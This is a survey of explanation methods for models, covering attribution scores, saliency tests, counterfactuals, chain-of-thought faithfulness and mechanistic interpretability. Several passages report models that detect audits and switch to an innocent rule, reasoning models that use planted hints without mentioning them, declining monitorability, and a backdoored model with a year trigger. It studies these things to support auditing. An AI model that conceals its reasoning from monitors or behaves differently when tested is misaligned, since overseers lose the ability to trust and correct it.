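B is not a ground of the decision, because the model never uses it. The conditional credit of 0.25 correctly reflects how much an observer can learn about the output from B, but would be false as an account of what produced the output. Janzing and colleagues therefore prefer the interventional version. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding facts in the world are related.

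*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the opposing argument that interventional scores can be wrong when variables are highly correlated. To score the case (1,1), the interventional version has to run the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. The paper proposes a third version that accounts for how the variables influence each other in the world and separates direct from indirect effects. An applicant deciding what to change in her life may well want this version, but it doesn't measure what the program used.

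Unnatural cases are useful for finding a model's grounds. Conditional credits depend only on the model's outputs for cases that occur in the data, so two models that agree on those cases get the same credits. The table below gives the credits for (1,1) under four rules, which match the four lending models that fitted one bank's file.

| The model outputs 1 if | Conditional credit (A, B) | Interventional credit (A, B) | Output for (0,1) | Output for (1,0) |
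|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B is 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is 1 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Interventional credits identify the models that read a single variable. They don't distinguish the model that needs both variables from the model that accepts either, even though changing A to 0 reverses the first model's output and not the second's. Running the models on (0,1) and (1,0) distinguishes all four.

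### Tiny changes and sufficient changes

A saliency map shows which pixels an image classifier is most sensitive to. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of the classifier's score for a class such as "dog" with respect to every pixel, and drew pixels with large derivatives brightly. A very small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot.

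A correct map of derivatives shows only how small changes to the inputs would affect the output. If a lender approves everyone who earns at least 40,000, an applicant who earns 55,000 is approved because of her income. But the derivative with respect to her income is zero, because a slightly different income would not change the decision.

Counterfactual explanations deal with larger changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible.

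A counterfactual explanation is the easiest of the four kinds to check, since one run of the model on the altered application confirms or refutes it. If correct, it shows that the variables it alters made a difference in this case, at least jointly, but not that nothing else would have. The same applicant might also have succeeded with a longer employment record, and which change counts as smaller depends on how we weigh pounds against years. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on external facts and do not describe the algorithm's internal logic. They regard this as an advantage, because applicants can act on such facts without understanding the algorithm.

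### Maps that survive a scrambled network

By 2018 researchers had many kinds of saliency map, and often judged them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

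Plain gradient maps changed, and so did those from GradCAM, which uses derivatives at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back to the pixels, produced nearly the same picture no matter how much of the network was random, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM. The maps from both guided methods looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

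Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. People could still see the shape of a bird in its maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative values separately, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, which anyone judging by eye would have missed.

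In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

Failing these tests is strong evidence that a method isn't faithful. But a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do, so passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer design of image model and found that its maps varied widely once the weights were random.

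### Models that recognise the test

LIME and SHAP analyze a model by running it on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built classifiers that judged real cases purely by race or gender but switched to a harmless rule when a case looked artificial. Their data covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants.

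With one harmless variable as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy above race for every test case in the defendant and community data, and above gender for 91% of cases in the loan data. SHAP ranked the sensitive variable below first place in 84% of cases for defendants, 100% for communities and 85% for loans. With two decoys this happened less often, in about 70% of cases. The classifiers disguised against SHAP were also imperfect, matching the openly biased ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

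Slack and colleagues built these classifiers on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces them. But the attack is a serious problem for a regulator auditing a company that has something to hide. It violates one of the conditions for a clean intervention, that an edit should affect the decision only through the edited variable. *SHLIME* (2025) is an example of continuing work on defences. Conditional credits would in principle avoid the attack, because they draw only on realistic cases, but they also give credit to variables the model never uses.

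### The same credit for opposite behaviour

Attribution scores can also mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, when the model adds up separate effects of each variable, its score for each variable depends only on that variable's own effect.

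A single variable *x*, spread evenly between −1 and 1, shows the difficulty. Completeness requires the credit for *x* to equal the model's output minus its average output. Consider two models, *f*(*x*) = *x* and *f*(*x*) = −*x*, at the point *x* = 0. Both output 0 at that point and average 0 overall, so *x* gets a credit of 0 in both models. Yet raising *x* increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. A credit of zero therefore doesn't mean that a variable has no effect, and here it doesn't show the direction of the effect either.

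The general theorem covers model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For any behaviour near the case and any credit, some model in the class has both. This is possible because adjusting a model far from the case can change the average that the credit depends on while leaving the model's behaviour near the case the same. So no rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from the credits can guarantee better results than random guessing.

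This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They used attribution scores to predict whether raising a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat chance by much on images.

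Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' measured risk. That conclusion may be true, but the scores alone don't establish it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related failure for very simple functions of correlated variables, and suggests scoring groups of variables together instead.

### What recent work has added

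Research since then has mostly confirmed the problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP scores mislead, and argues that the scores themselves are flawed and that approximating them only makes the problem worse. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on data with controlled properties, found that none was best in every case, and warns against choosing a method by reputation.

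A separate dispute is whether explanation methods should assign importance to variables that have no statistical link to what the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that LIME, SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals all do so, and treats this as a defect. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, even though the second alone carries no information about the signal. Someone using the importance scores to learn which variables are related to the signal could be misled. But the noise reading is a real ground of the model's output, so methods used to find grounds should include it.

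*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps respond to how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is for the task. In a well-known case, the map for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that happened to occur with one class. Many people took this as proof that such maps reveal what a model has learned. If the paper is right, the highlighted watermark is a good reason to test the model with the watermark removed, but it isn't yet evidence that the model relied on it.

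Even a faithful explanation may not reveal whether a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines this problem. Suppose an applicant learns that someone almost identical to her got the loan she didn't. If both should have received the same answer, the model was wrong about one of them, but the mistake may have been approving the other person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions sufficient to guarantee the same decision in nearby cases. At best, when an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, this shows an error somewhere near the applicant's case. They rate one variant of Shapley values even lower because it relies heavily on cases far from hers.

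The intuition may also be wrong. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence, such as errors in the applicant's data or relevant facts the model didn't use. They also suggest checking what equally well-supported models would have decided. If 30 of 100 such models approve her and 70 refuse, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is right. This is a better basis for an appeal than an attribution score, though it doesn't show how the lender's own model reached its answer.

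### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She argued that important decisions should be made with models people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a points-based scorecard. In her view, an explanation added afterwards is a second model, which could replace the original if the two always matched. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it can't tell which. Slack and colleagues summarise her further objection that such explanations present correlations instead of information about the original computation.

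*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about appeals. Someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation that another system built, and may succeed without addressing the model's actual reasoning.

The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues made this case in 2016, noting that a scorecard with five to ten variables is no use for classifying text. Rudin denies that the trade-off is inevitable, especially when the data is a table of meaningful variables. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. Her argument is persuasive for credit scoring but much less so for images and language, where nobody has found a short list of rules that performs as well as a large neural network.

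A readable rule also has to use variables that mean what their names suggest. Slack and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that bias is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model, because an innocent-looking variable can stand in for a protected one. For example, "years at current address" could partly stand in for age. The data can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention public records that belong to another person with the same name, in which case a rule about "court judgments" would use that other person's judgments.

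The problem is greater when a neural network supplies the named variable. Some image models first score concepts such as "striped" and then apply a readable rule to the scores. Anyone can inspect the rule, but whether the "striped" score responds only to stripes depends on what happens inside the network.

### What direct queries can settle

An auditor can verify that a variable mattered by running the model on two cases that differ only in that variable, as long as the model has no randomness and doesn't react to being tested. If either of two variables would have been enough to produce the decision, the auditor has to change both together.

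It takes more work to show that a variable didn't matter, since the next value might be the one that changes the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough if the output can't change faster than some known rate *L*. Suppose the auditor wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ of the case. With *n* random queries, her chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

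and she never raises a false alarm. For a rate of 1, an effect of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The cost rises steeply when variables may act in combination. For ten variables at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. A computer can often manage that, but a few hundred variables would be hopeless without further assumptions.

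No number of queries can establish how a model reaches its outputs. Janzing and colleagues list "implementation invariance" among the standard requirements for attribution methods, meaning that two models that give the same output for every input must get the same scores. This is sensible for describing a function, but a method that meets the requirement can't distinguish a model that checks whether a number is even by halving it from one that checks its last digit. Counterfactuals can't either, because they depend only on outputs. To support the claim that a lending model compared income with repayments, an auditor needs evidence about the steps between the application and the answer.

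## Do language models state what actually moved them?

Language models often give explanations that leave out something that influenced their answers. Experimenters can show this in particular cases by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Text a model writes before answering is better evidence of what influenced the answer than text it writes afterwards, because the model can use the earlier text to reach the answer.

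### Reasoning before the answer, reasons after it

Suppose a language model decides on loan applications and writes "Repayments would take 45% of her income" before refusing one. If an auditor changes 45% to 15% in that sentence and the model approves the loan, the sentence was one of the grounds for the refusal. If the model writes the sentence only after refusing, the sentence may accurately report the grounds, but it can't be one of them because the model had already decided.

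Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking a model to explain itself can change how accurate its answers are. If the request comes before the answer, it can influence the decision, even though an explanation given afterward can't.

A model may be unable to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attribute this to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Within one run, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. An early layer can use a late layer's result only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back on the next run. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

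So a chain of thought can contribute to an answer. We need a separate test to find out whether it also includes the other factors that contributed.

### Damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave a model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning short after each sentence, and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning.

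The experimenters also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. One question states that 30% of an imaginary population own a TV and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though the correct answer was still listed.

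Replacing a model's written reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, which is evidence against information being hidden in the phrasing. Larger models depended less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks.

If damaging a model's written reasoning changes its answer, the reasoning affected the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may reach the same answer another way once the reasoning is gone. Reasoning that did contribute may still omit something else that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues therefore say that each test can rule out only one kind of failure.

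### Planting a cue

The standard test for omissions goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts, they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. Young's own version runs as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
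2. Pick a wrong option at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3.

Chen, Benton and colleagues made the test well known in 2025 with *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. By Young's account, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models were trained to reason at length before answering. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

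Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Five kinds of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the runs where the answer changed. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard of acknowledgement.

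That standard affects the score. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young found that a keyword search scored the same 10,276 cases at 74.4%. Sending the cases it missed to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
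| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the keywords and panel counted 883 cases as acknowledged that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that they rejected. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude was supposed to check that the text treats the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B has mentioned the hint but may still have misstated how it affected the answer. Changing the scoring method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh,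 so rates from studies that score differently aren't comparable.

A more basic problem is that the hint doesn't cause every switch to the hinted option. A model's answers can vary from run to run, and Young asked each question only once without a hint. The remedy is a matched control, which repeats the experiment with everything relevant kept similar except the variable the claim is about, in this case by running each question more times without the hint. Suppose a model moves to option B in 3 of 100 such runs, and in 33 of 100 when a hint favours B. The hint then accounts for roughly 30 of the 33 switches, but we can't tell from the totals which 30, as with the shoppers and the stockings.

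Young also compared the reasoning with the reply a user would see. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the replies. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That may be right, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. To show that models suppress hints in particular, someone would have to check how often replies also omit equally important steps unrelated to any hint. Either way, a reader who sees only the reply learns much less about what moved the model.

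### What silence about a cue means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue experiment counts explanations as unfaithful when they may only be incomplete. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of parts, so any account of it in words has to leave some of it out.

To find out whether the reasoning mattered when it didn't mention the hint, they separated two routes from the hint to the answer. The hint might act on the answer directly, or it might change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p* be the probability the model gives to the hinted option, "old reasoning" the text it writes without the hint, and "new reasoning" the text it writes with it:

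direct effect = *p*(hint, old reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no hint, new reasoning) − *p*(no hint, old reasoning)

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of choosing the hinted option. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises that chance to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Removing the hint but pasting in the new reasoning raises it from 10% to 40%, so the indirect effect is 30 points.

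With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the professor. For some combinations of model and question set, it was larger than the direct effect. When metadata gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, as we would expect if the model took the answer from the metadata and then wrote reasoning to fit it.

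This is good evidence that a chain of thought can omit a cue without being a mere rationalisation. The professor's opinion changed which argument the model wrote, and the argument then helped to change the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the model omits the cue because sentences in a chain of thought generally serve a purpose, and mentioning the cue may not help it reach its answer. But the reader still misses something important, because the professor's opinion was a ground of the answer along with the argument it biased.

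Another of their results is less convincing. They drew many samples for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would acknowledge the hint. For one model with the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16. They take the rise as a sign that the samples that didn't mention the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, a model that acknowledges the hint in a random 13% of samples would reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), whatever its reason for omitting the hint from the other 87%. They reply that random acknowledgement should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas small models' rates barely rose for the metadata hint. But random acknowledgement would also produce little growth for a hint that models almost never acknowledge.

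### Do the tests suit explanations given after the answer?

Most tests of self-explanations change the input. If a model says it called a review negative because of the word "dreary", the experimenter deletes "dreary" and checks whether the verdict changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests don't suit language models, because they rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified and that language models violate:

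- **Same predictions, same reasoning.** A language model can give different answers and explanations when it gets the same prompt twice, so a single run proves little.
- **Similar inputs, similar reasoning.** Removing a comma can change a model's answer. A changed verdict may therefore reflect the edit itself rather than the loss of the deleted word.
- **Separate contributions from each part of the input.** A model may go on predicting a sentiment after someone has removed every word that expresses one. Unnatural text can also make it refuse to answer.

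Better tests can address the objections to single runs and small edits. An experimenter can repeat each run and compare deleting "dreary" with deleting some other adjective. If the verdict changes in 40 of 100 runs without "dreary" and in 38 of 100 without the other word, the explanation has almost no support. Results are harder to interpret when the sentiment words are missing. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged verdict can count against an explanation that cited the deleted words. But the model may also have used those words the first time and guessed the same verdict without them.

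Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's account as a set of arguments for and against a diagnosis, and check each against the patient. This makes sense when the reader can check the arguments independently, but it doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to know why the model refused her. Herrewijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

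Models also report on their own condition, such as "I'm uncertain". *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tests whether such reports change when only the wording of the model's context changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error. Each time a model used a tool, it had to rate its strain from 1 to 7. In some runs it could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state, but the tool had no effect on the task. In control runs, the extra tool only reported that the system was working.

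After using the relief tool, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. Claude's fell by 1.48 but didn't change after the neutral tool. The comparison with the neutral tool matters because models might use a tool when their ratings are at their highest and about to fall anyway. For GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low from the start, the difference between the tools was too small to be reliable. The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. When the models were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress, the effect remained in Gemini and Grok, while Claude stopped using the tool.

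These ratings clearly don't measure progress on the task, which stayed impossible throughout, but they may still be faithful. Changing the description didn't change the task, but it may have changed the model's internal state, in which case the lower rating could be an accurate report of that state. Szeider compares this to a patient who takes a sugar pill and really does feel less pain. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

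### When the model has to write it down

Chain of thought is easier to defend as evidence of what moved a model when the model can't do the task without it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to think out loud and merely tending to. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything, so whether it mentions the hint depends on that tendency. If using the hint takes a long calculation, the model has to do the calculation in the text.

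METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025; CoT means chain of thought). It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, all with whole-number answers so that lucky guesses were unlikely. It then gave the model clues, such as that the answer was the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model now got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

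Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't decode without writing, METR found only three in which a model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. This impressive result depends on METR accepting either one as sufficient. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and a model claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The model passes because its steps are visible. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they weren't reliable even on complex clues. The models' writing therefore showed the calculation much more reliably than its source.

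A model's written reasoning may be enough for someone watching for misconduct. METR gave a second model the reasoning but not the clue, and had it judge whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make models rely on clues, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary use.

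Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families on questions that each model could usually answer. When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted option without disclosing that it had followed the hint more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points to 38, the figure for GPT-5.5. It never exceeded 5 points when the hint took some arithmetic to decode, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4". Counting from A as 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. The models may have concealed less with these hints because they had to write the steps down, or they may have failed to decode the hint or not bothered.

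Which problems are hard also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing anything, but most of the other models couldn't. Even so, in a wider set of puzzles, including some the models could have solved silently, no model concealed its use of the hint in more than 30% of cases. That's encouraging, but training could change this behavior.

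Korbak and colleagues warned that this protection could wear off. Training that rewards tidy or short reasoning might teach models to leave steps out, and new model designs might do long calculations without any text. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it avoids strong training pressure on chains of thought, and that it will report in its system cards how well observers can monitor them. Its model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Shorter outputs can't fully explain the decrease, because Astra also did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect some behaviour from the reasoning, so the decrease makes Astra's text weaker evidence of what the model is doing, but doesn't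 mean that its stated reasons are false more often.

### Two kinds of silence

Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant but approves her when an auditor changes only her postcode. When asked to explain the refusal, the model cites her income but not her postcode. The auditor has shown that the explanation omits one of the grounds for the decision, but the model could have produced exactly the same words in at least two ways. It may have written the explanation from the application and the verdict, without using any record of the postcode's effect. Or it may have used such a record and left the postcode out, perhaps because training discouraged it from mentioning postcodes.

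Herrewijnen and colleagues think that models have no access to the process behind their answers. That would support the idea that the model never drew on the record. But when a Transformer produces later words, it can use the activations from earlier positions as well as the words themselves, so a trace of the postcode's effect may still be available when the model explains its answer.

An explanation that mentions the postcode may draw on information inside the model about the postcode's effect, or it may be a guess that any outsider could make after seeing the postcode on the form. Counting mentions can't distinguish the two. It also can't show whether an explanation that omits the postcode was written without using that information, or used it and left it out. Telling these cases apart requires testing whether information about the postcode's effect reaches the computation that writes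 the explanation.

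## How can a claimed ground be tested inside the model?

Researchers test a claimed ground by finding the part of the network that supposedly carries it, changing that part during a run, and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts. These experiments can show what the part does, but deciding whether a label such as "low income" correctly describes what it carries also requires human judgement.

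### What counts as a mechanism

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities are organised so that they regularly produce some result. To explain how the heart moves blood, we name its chambers and valves and describe what each does and in what order. A formula relating heart rate to blood flow wouldn't describe the mechanism, even if it predicted the flow perfectly.

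Craver later proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether something is part of a mechanism. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and activating the whole must change what the part does. Stopping someone's heart stops them recognising words, but showing them words makes no particular difference to their heart, so the heart isn't part of the mechanism for recognising words. Critics object that activating the whole already includes activating its parts, so the second half of the test isn't a separate intervention. This is less of a problem for a neural network, because an experimenter activates it by changing its input, which is separate from the layers that follow. Neurons in a lending model would pass the test if changing an applicant's income changed the neurons' activity, and changing that activity changed the decision.

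Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network but not the surrounding software that picks tokens or runs other tools. An ontic explanation names things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from input to output, and a falsifiable one could be shown to be wrong. By this definition, reading a chain of thought isn't mechanistic interpretability, because the text comes from many runs of the network and the program that links them.

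They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. For example, if a program tests whether a number is even by halving it, the explanation "it checks the last digit" is behaviourally faithful but wrong about every step.

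This assumes that the network contains an orderly procedure to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may instead have memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty shortcuts. They conjecture that people can understand the procedures networks learn, and think mechanistic interpretability would be hopeless if this were false.

On one account, an activation must meet three requirements to represent a property such as low income. It must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the activation misrepresent the property, so that the network treats a high income as a low one. Different experiments test each requirement.

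### Finding the information

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. To look for income in a lending model, a researcher could record the activations for 5,000 applications, train a probe to tell incomes below 40,000 from higher ones, and test it on new applications. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about income, or about something correlated with income in the data.

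The network may still ignore information that a probe can recover from it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) show this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a tiny network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One unit computes *a* + *b*, another computes *a* + *b* + *c*, and a third copies *c*. The output reads only the second unit. Given (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers *a* + *b* perfectly, yet overwriting that unit with any number would leave the output at 6.

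A powerful probe may also work out the property from other information in the model. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. If it reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the arbitrary ones, most of its success may come from its own ability to learn. A failed probe is inconclusive too, since the model may contain the information in a form the probe can't read.

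*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends probes mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which other experiments must then test. Probes can also work well as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave when its prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple probe distinguished triggered prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An alarm only has to go off at the right time, so a probe can serve as one even if the network doesn't use the signal the probe detects.

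### Removing the information

Ablation tests whether the network needs a part, by replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If *M* measures how well the model performs some behaviour, one score for how necessary the part is to that behaviour is

necessity = 1 − *M*(with the part ablated) / *M*(normal)

Suppose a model agrees with the bank's rules on 90% of applications, and on 45% after a researcher ablates 50 neurons. The score is 1 − 45/90 = 0.5. If ablating 50 random neurons gives nearly the same score, the result is little evidence that the chosen neurons matter more than others, so Barez and colleagues ask for that comparison.

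A more selective method, amnesic probing, removes only what a probe has found. If the probe reads the property along a direction *w*, the experimenter subtracts the component of the activation *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Removing the component of *h* = (3, 4) along the income direction *w* = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model then makes worse decisions, it probably relied on something in the removed component, though not necessarily income, because the same direction can carry other information. If its decisions don't change, the model may have ignored income, or it may have a second copy elsewhere that it uses when the first is removed.

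The opposite experiment keeps one circuit intact and replaces everything else to test whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Such a circuit may capture the main route to a decision, but the unexplained 20–40% could still matter in an unusual case.

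### Replacing it with something else

Ablation can show that a part matters but not what it contributes. To learn that, the experimenter needs to put in a different value and see whether the output changes accordingly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses the example of a very small network with two true-or-false inputs. Given "false, true", its two internal units hold −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Setting the first unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

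In activation patching, the new value usually comes from another run of the same model. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a part *S* on an input *x* as

*s* = *M*(normal run on *x*) − *M*(run on *x* with *S* taken from the other run)

Suppose a lending model approves applicants with a positive score. It gives an applicant who earns 25,000 a score of −2, and an otherwise identical invented applicant who earns 55,000 a score of +3. A researcher reruns the first application but copies in one group of activations from the second, and the score comes out at +1. This patch raised the score by 3 points, which is 60% of the 5-point gap between the two applicants, and turned a refusal into an approval.

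This is much better evidence than a successful probe, because the patch made the model treat a low earner like a high earner. But the two applications have to match in everything except income. If the second applicant also lived in the north, the patch might have carried her address instead.

A part that passes this test might still affect the decision in a different way from the one claimed. Suppose the bank says it refuses people with low incomes because they couldn't afford the repayments. The model might instead use income to guess whether applicants come from a poor neighbourhood, and refuse them if so. Raising the income on the form would reverse the refusal either way.

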